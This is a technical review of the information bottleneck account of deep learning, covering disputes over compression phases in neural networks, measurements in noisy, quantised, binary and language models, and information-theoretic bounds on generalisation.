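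### Tishby's reply

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied in the conference's public reviews under the heading "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators and still saw no compression. In 2019 a group led by Morteza Noshad tested a new estimator on the ReLU counterexample and found both phases.

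Better estimation could not settle this, because in a network without noise I(X;Z) is either infinite or constant during training. Each method therefore adds its own bins or noise and measures a different quantity. Saxe and colleagues made this point, and their linear networks support it, since they could calculate the mutual information exactly only after assuming noise.

### Networks that really are noisy

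To make I(X;Z) finite, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron. They did this during both training and use, so I(X;Z) described the network as it actually ran. Small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy. An MNIST network made about 50 mistakes on the validation images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

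They explain compression with one tanh neuron and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. With noise, each input produces a small cloud of outputs, and I(X;Z) is roughly the information about which cloud one is looking at. If the inputs are equally likely, the numbers work out as follows:

1. At the start w is 0, the four clouds coincide, and I(X;Z) is 0.
2. As w grows the clouds separate, and I(X;Z) approaches log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
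3. The outputs for −3 and −1 both approach −1 and merge. Three distinguishable clouds remain, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and I(X;Z) is 1.5 bits.
4. The output for 1 joins them. Two clouds remain, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and I(X;Z) is 0.811 bits.

The entropy of the label is also 0.811 bits, so the neuron ends up with a minimal sufficient representation. In their simulation, the two mergers happened around epochs 1,000 and 10,000. With more noise, the three inputs of the first class were indistinguishable from the start, so I(X;Z) only rose as the classes moved apart.

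Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the 2017 network with noise. In the tanh version, I(X;Z) rose and later fell as inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters. When they kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops most neurons from saturating, the clusters did not form and the compression disappeared. Accuracy was 97% with compression and 98% without. The ReLU version hardly compressed, because its positive activities could spread without limit. But saturation isn't necessary for compression, since a linear version also lost information as its activity formed clusters in the narrower layers.

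The entropy of the bin numbers in the earlier measurements differed from the true I(X;Z) of the noisy networks, but the two rose and fell together because both depend on how tightly the activity clusters. So the 2017 experiment measured a real property of the layers' geometry, but under the wrong name. In *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 overview of the bottleneck work, Shwartz-Ziv cited the clustering result without disputing it.

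The match between information and clustering depends on the noise level. When Goldfeld and colleagues doubled the noise in the tanh network from 0.005 to 0.01, clusters still formed, but I(X;Z) fell only slightly because the noise had already blurred the differences within each class. Binning also fails to detect clustering in large networks. In an MNIST network with convolutional layers, even two bins per neuron gave nearly all 10,000 images their own codes, and the entropy stayed at about ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats in every layer throughout training. The clusters were still visible in the distances between activities. After a single epoch, images of the same digit lay closer together in the last two layers than images of different digits.

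*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) measured larger noisy layers by first using a separate network to reduce the input and each layer's activity to four numbers. It reports no clear large-scale compression phase in a ten-class classifier, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. The first switch from fitting to compression came when the loss began to fall faster, whereas in the 2017 account compression begins after the error has become small.

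### Exact measurement in low-precision networks

Lorenzen and colleagues computed I(X;Z) exactly, without added noise or bins. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a layer in a real network has only finitely many states. With the usual 32 bits per number, there are too many states for any information to get lost, so they built rounding into the network during training and limited each neuron's output to 256 values (8 bits). They could then count the states.

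They ran the 2017 problem 50 times for each type of neuron, with these results:

| Layer | tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | fitting, then compression | fitting, then compression |
| Last hidden layer | fitting, interrupted by a brief compression, then compression | fitting, then a slight further rise |
| Earlier hidden layers | almost constant, near the maximum | fitting, with little or no compression |

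Both sides of the 2017 dispute were therefore partly right. Compression does occur in tanh networks when the measurement adds no artifacts, but only near the output, and ReLU hidden layers did not compress on this problem. The early tanh layers stay near 12 bits because they have far more possible states than the 4,096 input patterns. Even three neurons with 256 values each have about 16.8 million states.

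On MNIST, a ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons compressed a little around epoch 1,500 but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but every layer except the last kept the maximum information throughout training, so the information plane showed no compression in those layers. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that exact computation makes the information bottleneck a limited tool for analysing deep learning. They also found that estimating information with 30 bins in a ReLU network can give later layers more label information than earlier ones, which is impossible for the true quantities.

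Lorenzen and colleagues list 21 such studies from a review by Bernhard Geiger. Six found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the six that did not is by Schwartz-Ziv himself, with Alexander Alemi. The review stressed that the outcome depends strongly on the choice of estimator. The disagreement is hard to explain otherwise, since several of the studies used similar networks.

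### Why the layers of an error-free classifier cannot trade off

The 2015 picture of layers that give up label information in exchange for compression has a separate problem, which no choice of estimator affects. Kolchinsky and colleagues derive it from Fano's inequality, which relates a classifier's mistakes to the uncertainty about the label. Suppose there are K classes and a guess from the last hidden layer Z is wrong with probability e. Somebody who knows the guess can be uncertain about two things:

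- Whether the guess is wrong, which is at most h(e) bits, with h the same entropy function as before.
- If it is wrong, which of the other K − 1 classes is correct. This is at most log₂(K − 1) bits, and it matters only a fraction e of the time.

The layer determines the guess, so the uncertainty given Z can't be larger:

H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

If a classifier makes no errors, e = 0, so H(Y|Z) = 0 and I(Z;Y) = H(Y). Earlier layers hold at least as much label information as the last one, and no layer can hold more than H(Y), so I(Z;Y) = H(Y) in every layer. All layers therefore lie on a horizontal line at height H(Y) in the information plane and can differ only in I(X;Z).

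This applies to any data on which the network makes no mistakes, and large networks commonly reach zero error on their training data. If the network makes a few mistakes, there is still little room for a trade-off. With ten classes and an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.081 + 0.032 = 0.11 bits, so I(Z;Y) can differ between layers by at most 0.11 out of about 3.32 bits.

Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that a strict trade-off was possible in the 2017 problem because its labels were deliberately noisy. But with two classes and an error rate of only 3%, the bound is h(0.03) = 0.19 bits, so the true label information of the layers could not have differed by more than that. The argument does not settle whether training favours compression. Later layers may hold the same label information as earlier ones but far less information about the input, which would bring them closer to the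 minimal sufficient representation.

### The 2026 measurements

By 2026, few researchers still defended the original account in full. Recent studies address narrower questions about larger networks, and each measures a different substitute for I(X;Z).

Goldfeld and colleagues linked compression to clustering within single networks as they trained, while Adilova and colleagues found that, among finished networks with class-specific references, lower information went with looser clusters. The findings are compatible because Goldfeld and colleagues held the noise constant, so only tighter clusters could reduce information, whereas the networks Adilova and colleagues studied learned how much noise to add.

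For networks with dropout noise of a fixed size, Adilova and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushed the clusters together or apart. The correlation between information and looseness was −0.54 in a set of underfitted networks, 0.27 in networks that trained normally and 0.37 in overfitted ones. They suspect that both quantities depend on how well a network generalises, but left that for future work. Their measurements cover only the end of training, so they do not show whether a compression phase occurs.

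In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi measured how much of a layer's own input a simple decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. They tested nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. In seven networks, the score fell from close to 1 in the first convolutional layer that combines neighbouring positions to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it ended at 0.79.

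Most of this fall comes from the architecture, although it resembles the compression that Tishby predicted. Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the test after replacing each layer's trained weights with random ones. The trained layers were less recoverable on average than the random ones in 10 of the 13 networks, which also included classifiers for smaller photographs, but the average difference was never larger than 0.103. The best predictor of a layer's score was the number of independent directions in which its input varies, divided by its number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50 with identical dimensions had scores of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and their ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6.

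Training also has partly cancelling effects on how easily a layer's input can be recovered. Copying only the trained weights' singular vectors, which describe the directions a layer responds to, into a random layer usually made its input easier to recover, while copying how rarely the trained neurons are active made it harder in all 13 networks. As Spiridonov and colleagues say, the score isn't mutual information. It depends on the decoder and gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot. Each score also covers only one layer, so the scores can't be combined into an I(X;Z) for the whole network.

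The strongest recent evidence for two phases comes from language models. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) examined OLMo2, a family of models with published copies saved during training. Here X is the text before a given point and Y is the text after it. They scaled each internal vector to length 1, compared it with a set of random directions, and estimated entropy from how the vectors spread over those directions. Unlike ordinary binning, this method takes little enough computation to use on models with billions of parameters.

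In the 7-billion-parameter model, I(Z;Y) first rose, and then I(X;Z) slowly fell for most of training. The fall began roughly when the prediction loss levelled off, as in the 2017 account. The 32-billion model behaved similarly. The 1-billion model also began with a rise in I(Z;Y), but it then oscillated and drifted away from what Conklin and colleagues call the optimal bound. At the end of training, models from several other families lay close to the bound and to one another.

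That bound is the line I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y), which they acknowledge is looser than the true information curve. A model near the line has about as much information about the following text as about the preceding text, but it is not necessarily on the curve. Like the bins, the entropy estimate depends on how the vectors are spread out in space.

Most of the analysis uses only the current token (a word or piece of a word) as X, although the model computes Z from as many as 512 tokens. Long passages almost never repeat, so it is impossible to estimate H(Z|X) for the full preceding text. With only the current token as X, the chain Y–X–Z fails, because Z can hold information about the next word that comes from earlier words rather than the current one. The data processing inequality then no longer guarantees that the line is a limit.

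Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases when X was the last two, three or four tokens, which strengthens the result. But I(Z;Y) fell along with I(X;Z) in these cases, and four tokens are still a small part of the context. They also found that a smaller share of the information in the larger models is about the current token, and a larger share about its context, than in the smallest model. Some of the measured compression may therefore come from vectors encoding less about the most recent tokens and more about earlier ones, in which case I(X;Z) for the full text need not have fallen.

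## Does compression help a classifier generalise?

A network that classifies its training photographs perfectly may still fail on new ones. The generalisation gap is the average loss on new inputs minus the average loss on the training sample. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky argued from theory that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". This could be taken to mean that a low I(X;Z) guarantees a small gap, or that trained networks generalise because they compress. Either could be true without the other, since a network may generalise for reasons unrelated to the guarantee, and compression may help in practice even if nobody can prove a useful bound.

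### What the 2010 bounds cover

The 1999 method requires the true distribution p(x,y), but in practice people use the frequencies in a sample, so their estimates of I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) can be wrong. In the 2010 journal version of their paper, Shamir and colleagues limited these errors. Suppose Z has K values, Y has M values, the sample has n examples, and the designer chose the encoder before seeing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of I(Z;Y) is then wrong by at most

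(3K + 2) ln n √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2n) + ((M + 1)(K + 1) − 4)/n nats.

The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, because the encoder turns every photograph into one of K symbols and we only have to estimate from the sample how often each symbol occurs with each label. If the labels are cat and dog and Z names one of them, K and M are both 2. With 10,000 photographs, the bound on the error is 1.57 bits at 95% confidence, which is useless because the label has only 1 bit of entropy. With a million photographs, the bound is 0.24 bits, or 0.94 bits if Z has ten values.

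If the designer uses the same sample to choose the encoder, the limit again depends on the number of possible inputs. It grows roughly as the square root of K × (number of inputs) / n. In Slonim and Tishby's experiment, which grouped 5,765 words into 50 clusters, K times the number of inputs is about 290,000, so the sample would need far more words than that to make the limit small. Photographs have vastly more possible inputs. Both results also limit errors in estimating information, not classification errors.

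### Replacing K by 2 to the power I(X;Z)

Shamir and colleagues proved the bound for a fixed encoder in terms of K, the number of values Z can take. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) replaced K with 2^I(X;Z), arguing that the effective description length of Z measures its complexity better than the number of its values. This replacement is a heuristic, which they did not prove.

If Z has 1,024 equally likely values and no noise, I(X;Z) is 10 bits and 2^I(X;Z) equals the number of values. The two can differ greatly when some values are rare. Suppose an encoder outputs a blank for 99% of photographs and one of 2²⁰ equally likely symbols for the rest. I(X;Z) is then 0.28 bits, so 2^I(X;Z) is 1.2, although Z has more than a million values. In a sample of 10,000 photographs, about 100 get one of the rare symbols, and nearly all of these symbols differ. A classifier trained on this sample therefore learns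 almost nothing about which labels go with the other million symbols.

The rare symbols affect only 1% of photographs, so they matter only when the target error is below 1%. For two classes and features chosen in advance, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed that about 2^(6H(Z)/ε)/ε² examples are enough to keep the gap below ε, leaving out a small term for the confidence level. They also showed that the division by ε in the exponent is unavoidable, because some distributions need about 2^((H(Z) − 1)/ε) examples. With 2 bits of entropy and an error of 1%, that is 2¹⁰⁰ examples. An exponential rule therefore holds, but it is too weak to explain why real networks generalise from thousands of examples.

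The 2010 paper does include a bound that contains I(X;Z), under a square root next to K, and it holds even for encoders chosen from the sample. But Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that one of the bound's constants is larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest input, so it is at least as large as the number of possible inputs. The bound therefore becomes useful only once the sample contains nearly every possible input several times.

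Even a perfect upper bound on the generalisation gap would not show that compression is necessary. If the bound rises with I(X;Z), so does the worst-case gap, but a particular network with a high I(X;Z) may have a gap far below its bound.

### An encoder fixed in advance

In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and co-authors conjectured a bound on the generalisation gap itself:

gap ≤ √((2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

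Kawaguchi and colleagues describe its proof as incomplete. Their 2023 paper proves a stronger result for an encoder that does not depend on the training sample, such as one trained on a large public collection of photographs and then frozen while the last layers learn a new task. With high probability, and up to logarithmic and other factors, the gap is at most about

√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n)

This changes the conjecture by moving the information out of the exponent and replacing I(X;Z) with the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y). The replacement matters because, when each input has only one possible label, a useful classifier can have zero I(X;Z|Y) but not zero I(X;Z).

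Take 60,000 images in ten equally common classes, with labels fixed by the images and a sufficient Z:

| I(X;Z) in bits | I(X;Z\|Y) in bits | Conjectured limit on the gap (δ = 0.05) | √((I(X;Z\|Y) + 1)/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 6.68 | 0.093 | 0.011 |
| 15.9 | 12.6 | 0.707 | 0.015 |

The last column leaves out the theorem's other factors, so it shows only how the bound grows.

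The proof uses the fact that, once the label is known, Z almost always falls in a set of about 2^I(X;Z|Y) typical values. Kawaguchi and colleagues treat the rare remaining values separately and apply a recent result on random counts that depends on the number of typical values only through its logarithm.

However, the omitted factors can be large. Let X have 2²⁰ equally likely values, each with a fixed label chosen by a coin toss, and let the encoder output X unchanged. A decoder that memorises 10,000 training examples and guesses on all other inputs makes no training errors but is wrong on almost half of new inputs. I(X;Z|Y) is 19 bits, so the square root is only 0.045, and the other factors must raise the bound to at least the actual gap of almost one half. The theorem treats these factors as nearly constant while n grows and the set of inputs stays fixed. *Minimum Description Length and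 Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) lists the 2010 and 2023 results among bounds that appear vacuous in most settings, meaning that they allow any gap. It gives a different bound that depends only on the encoder.

### Why random labels require a second term

Most networks learn their encoder and their final layers from the same sample, so the bound for a fixed encoder doesn't apply to them. Suppose the memorising encoder described earlier, which outputs the given label for each training photograph and a constant for all others, is trained on 10,000 photographs labelled at random from ten classes. Training error is zero and test error is 90%, but I(X;Z|Y) is practically zero, so the bound would wrongly limit the gap between the two errors to about one percentage point.

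The encoder, however, holds a lot of information about the training sample. Anyone who has the encoder and the photographs can read off all the labels, which takes 10,000 × 3.32 = 33,200 bits. Kawaguchi and colleagues add exactly this quantity, the mutual information between the learned encoder φ and the training sample S. For an encoder learned from the sample, the main part of the bound becomes

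√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) ln 2 / n)

For the memorising network this is √2.3 = 1.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound correctly gives no assurance.

To handle the unknown encoder, the proof considers a list of about 2^I(φ;S) encoders, one of which training almost always produces. The fixed-encoder bound holds with high probability for each encoder on the list. Making it hold for all of them at once adds a term equal to the logarithm of the list's length, I(φ;S) bits.

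One can apply the bound to any layer and keep the smallest result. An early layer holds more superfluous information about the input, but the encoder up to that layer has fewer weights that could have stored information about the training sample. If the whole network is the encoder, the bound depends only on how much information all its weights contain about the sample.

For a network trained in the usual way, low I(X;Z) alone does not guarantee a small generalisation gap. Low I(X;Z|Y) and low I(φ;S) together do limit the gap, subject to the caveat about the other factors. Kawaguchi and colleagues call this one way to control the gap but "not the only or necessary way".

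### Do these quantities predict the gap?

In a first experiment, they trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, and held I(X;Z) close to 1.5 in all of them. The generalisation gap still varied, and its linear correlation with I(X;Z|Y) was 0.38. Adding the information in the encoder's weights raised the correlation only to 0.41.

The second experiment used 540 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks differed in architecture, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and each trained on 15,000 images. The researchers added noise to the layers after training so they could measure I(X;Z). They estimated the information in the weights by approximating the distribution of trained weights over several training sets with Gaussian distributions.

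| Quantity | Rank correlation with the gap in loss | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;Z), smallest over layers | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| I(X;Z\|Y), smallest over layers | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Information about the training set in all weights | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) plus information in the encoder's weights, smallest over layers | 0.86 | 0.85 |

More compressed networks tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, and the combined quantity from the theorem did best on both measures. But the average I(X;Z) came within 0.02 of it in rank correlation. Replacing I(X;Z) with I(X;Z|Y) matters a lot in the theory but made no practical difference.

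These correlations also can't establish that compression causes good generalisation. Weight decay, for instance, may reduce the generalisation gap and I(X;Z) through separate mechanisms.

### Limiting the information in the weights

Achille and Soatto had already moved the bottleneck from the representation to the weights. Their quantity is I(W;S), the information that the trained weights W hold about the training sample S. They split the ordinary cross-entropy loss into four parts, one of which is negative: information about the training labels that the weights have memorised and that has nothing to do with the underlying pattern. Training can therefore lower the loss by memorising. Learning the true pattern takes a limited amount of information, however large the sample, whereas memorising takes an amount that grows in proportion to the sample. They therefore added a penalty:

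cross-entropy on the whole training sample + I(W;S)/β

(Their β is the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β in this report's notation.) Since I(W;S) is too hard to compute, they multiplied every weight by random noise and learned the amount of noise during training. A noisier weight can store less about the sample, and they replaced I(W;S) with a simple formula in the noise levels.

Memorising a random label drawn from ten equally likely classes reduces cross-entropy by ln 10 = 2.30 nats and adds at least 2.30/β nats of penalty. The reduction exceeds the penalty only if β is above 1, so the theory predicts that a network will memorise all the random labels when β is above 1 and none when it is below 1, regardless of architecture or sample size.

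Achille and Soatto tested this on CIFAR-10 with random labels. A small version of AlexNet, an older image network, switched between memorising all the labels and memorising none near β = 1, for samples of various sizes. Two other architectures, trained on 10,000 images, switched at similar values, though all three needed a slightly weaker penalty than predicted before they would memorise. The researchers then trained on 30,000 images with a weak penalty, replacing more and more of the true labels with random ones. With entirely random labels, the weights held about 3 nats more per image than with true ones, close to the 2.30 nats in a label.

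With true labels, a wide range of penalties stronger than the critical one let the network fit the data without much overfitting. The information in the weights tracked test error better than the number of weights did. Test error levelled off as weights were added, but varying the information penalty gave the familiar curve in which both too little and too much complexity raise the error.

Achille and Soatto prove that in a linear layer with noisy weights, under some further assumptions, reducing the information in the weights lowers the upper limit on I(X;Z). Compressed representations could therefore be a by-product of weights that store little about the training sample, rather than a cause of good generalisation. In a test on handwritten digits overlaid with random squares, reducing the information in the weights reduced the representation's estimated information about the squares, while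 its information about the digit stayed the same.

The theory does not give a numerical guarantee for these networks. The formula that replaces I(W;S) contains an arbitrary constant, and Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this makes the corresponding bound on test error vacuous.

### Networks that generalise without compressing

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the ReLU networks in the dispute over Tishby's two phases generalise well although they hardly compress. Reversible networks are a clearer example. They consist largely of blocks whose input can be recomputed from their output, so these blocks cannot lose information about the photograph. Adilova and colleagues point out that such networks can barely gather each class into a tight cluster, yet generalise as well as leading designs. Compression in these layers is therefore not necessary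 for generalisation.

Compression may still help. Testing whether it usually does requires reliable values of I(X;Z) for many networks, and *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) provides them for 375. Every hidden neuron measured in the paper outputs 0 or 1, so I(X;Z) is finite and equals the entropy of the layer's pattern of zeros and ones. Nothnagel and Geiger measured only narrow layers because 10,000 test images are enough for a reliable estimate with only about ten neurons. In wider layers, nearly every image gets its own pattern, which is the same problem that binning has in large networks.

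In a large majority of the experiments with weight decay, I(X;Z) ended at least 25% below its peak. In one network trained on handwritten digits, it ended only slightly above log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the network had nearly one pattern per digit. But networks with a lower final I(X;Z) were not consistently more accurate, and the relation depended on the dataset, the architecture and the weight decay. On CIFAR-10, one network with mediocre accuracy compressed early in training, before its layers had gained much information about the label.

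This is the best direct evidence against a general causal link, although it comes from narrow layers and mostly small networks. It is consistent with the CIFAR-10 correlations that Kawaguchi and colleagues found, because a relation can hold within one family of networks and not in another. The correlation can also depend on how well the networks are trained. Adilova and colleagues had to include slightly underfitted and slightly overfitted networks to get enough variation in I(X;Z), and such a mixture can produce a correlation between compression and generalisation that would be hard to find among well-trained networks.

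### Description length

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, returned to the question with a different measure of compression. The minimum description length principle prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the bits needed to describe the model itself. They measured the model's description length without writing down any weights.

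Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the training photographs, but only Alice has the labels. They agree on a network and a training procedure, and Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. For the first block, she spends log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per label if there are ten classes.
2. Both train the network on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice encodes the next block using the network's predictions, so a label that the network gave probability q costs log₂(1/q) bits.
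4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

The regret is the number of bits Alice sent minus the number she would have needed with the final network, which was trained on all the labels. For 10,000 random labels, earlier labels do not help to predict later ones, so Alice must send at least 33,200 bits on average. If the final network has memorised the labels, she would need almost no bits with it, so the regret is about 33,200 bits, the same as the information that the memorising encoder held about its sample. With true labels, the predictions soon improve and the regret is much smaller.

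Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that training tends to produce. They also show that the description length of the weights bounds Kawaguchi and colleagues' extra term, the encoder information I(φ;S), from above, so this term is small when the weights have a short description. The result does not bound the other term, I(X;Z|Y).

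The theorem about regret applies only when the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as an ideal observer could from only the photographs, the weights and the behaviour of the training procedure. This condition fails for badly underfitted networks and can fail under strong memorisation, when the weights almost identify the labels. Nobody can check it directly for a real network.

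They then derive a bound on test error, but it is vacuous for every sample size. A random draw splits a pool of examples into a training part and a test part, and the bound grows with the length of the description needed to specify both the weights and the split. Consider a classifier that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. The chance that a random split puts all its errors in the test part is one divided by the number of possible splits. Since the bound already allows for events that rare, it can't rule out this classifier even if the regret is zero. The version for randomised training has the same defect.

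The empirical results are much stronger. Yang and colleagues trained 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10, using the same grid of settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues, and sent the labels in 40 blocks of increasing size. Regret had a linear correlation of 0.92 with both the gap in loss and the gap in error rate. The best correlations in the 2023 paper were 0.85 for loss and 0.76 for error rate. The relation was similarly strong across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, except for three severely underfitted ones with negative regret.

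Regret correlates with the generalisation gap partly because the two are calculated in similar ways. Each block tests a network on labels it has not seen, so the total is a sum of losses on new examples, and regret subtracts the final loss on the training sample. The generalisation gap is also a loss on new examples minus a loss on the training sample. A correlation above 0.9 makes regret a good predictor that needs no separate test set, but it is weak evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation. It is no evidence about I(X;Z), which is not used to calculate regret.
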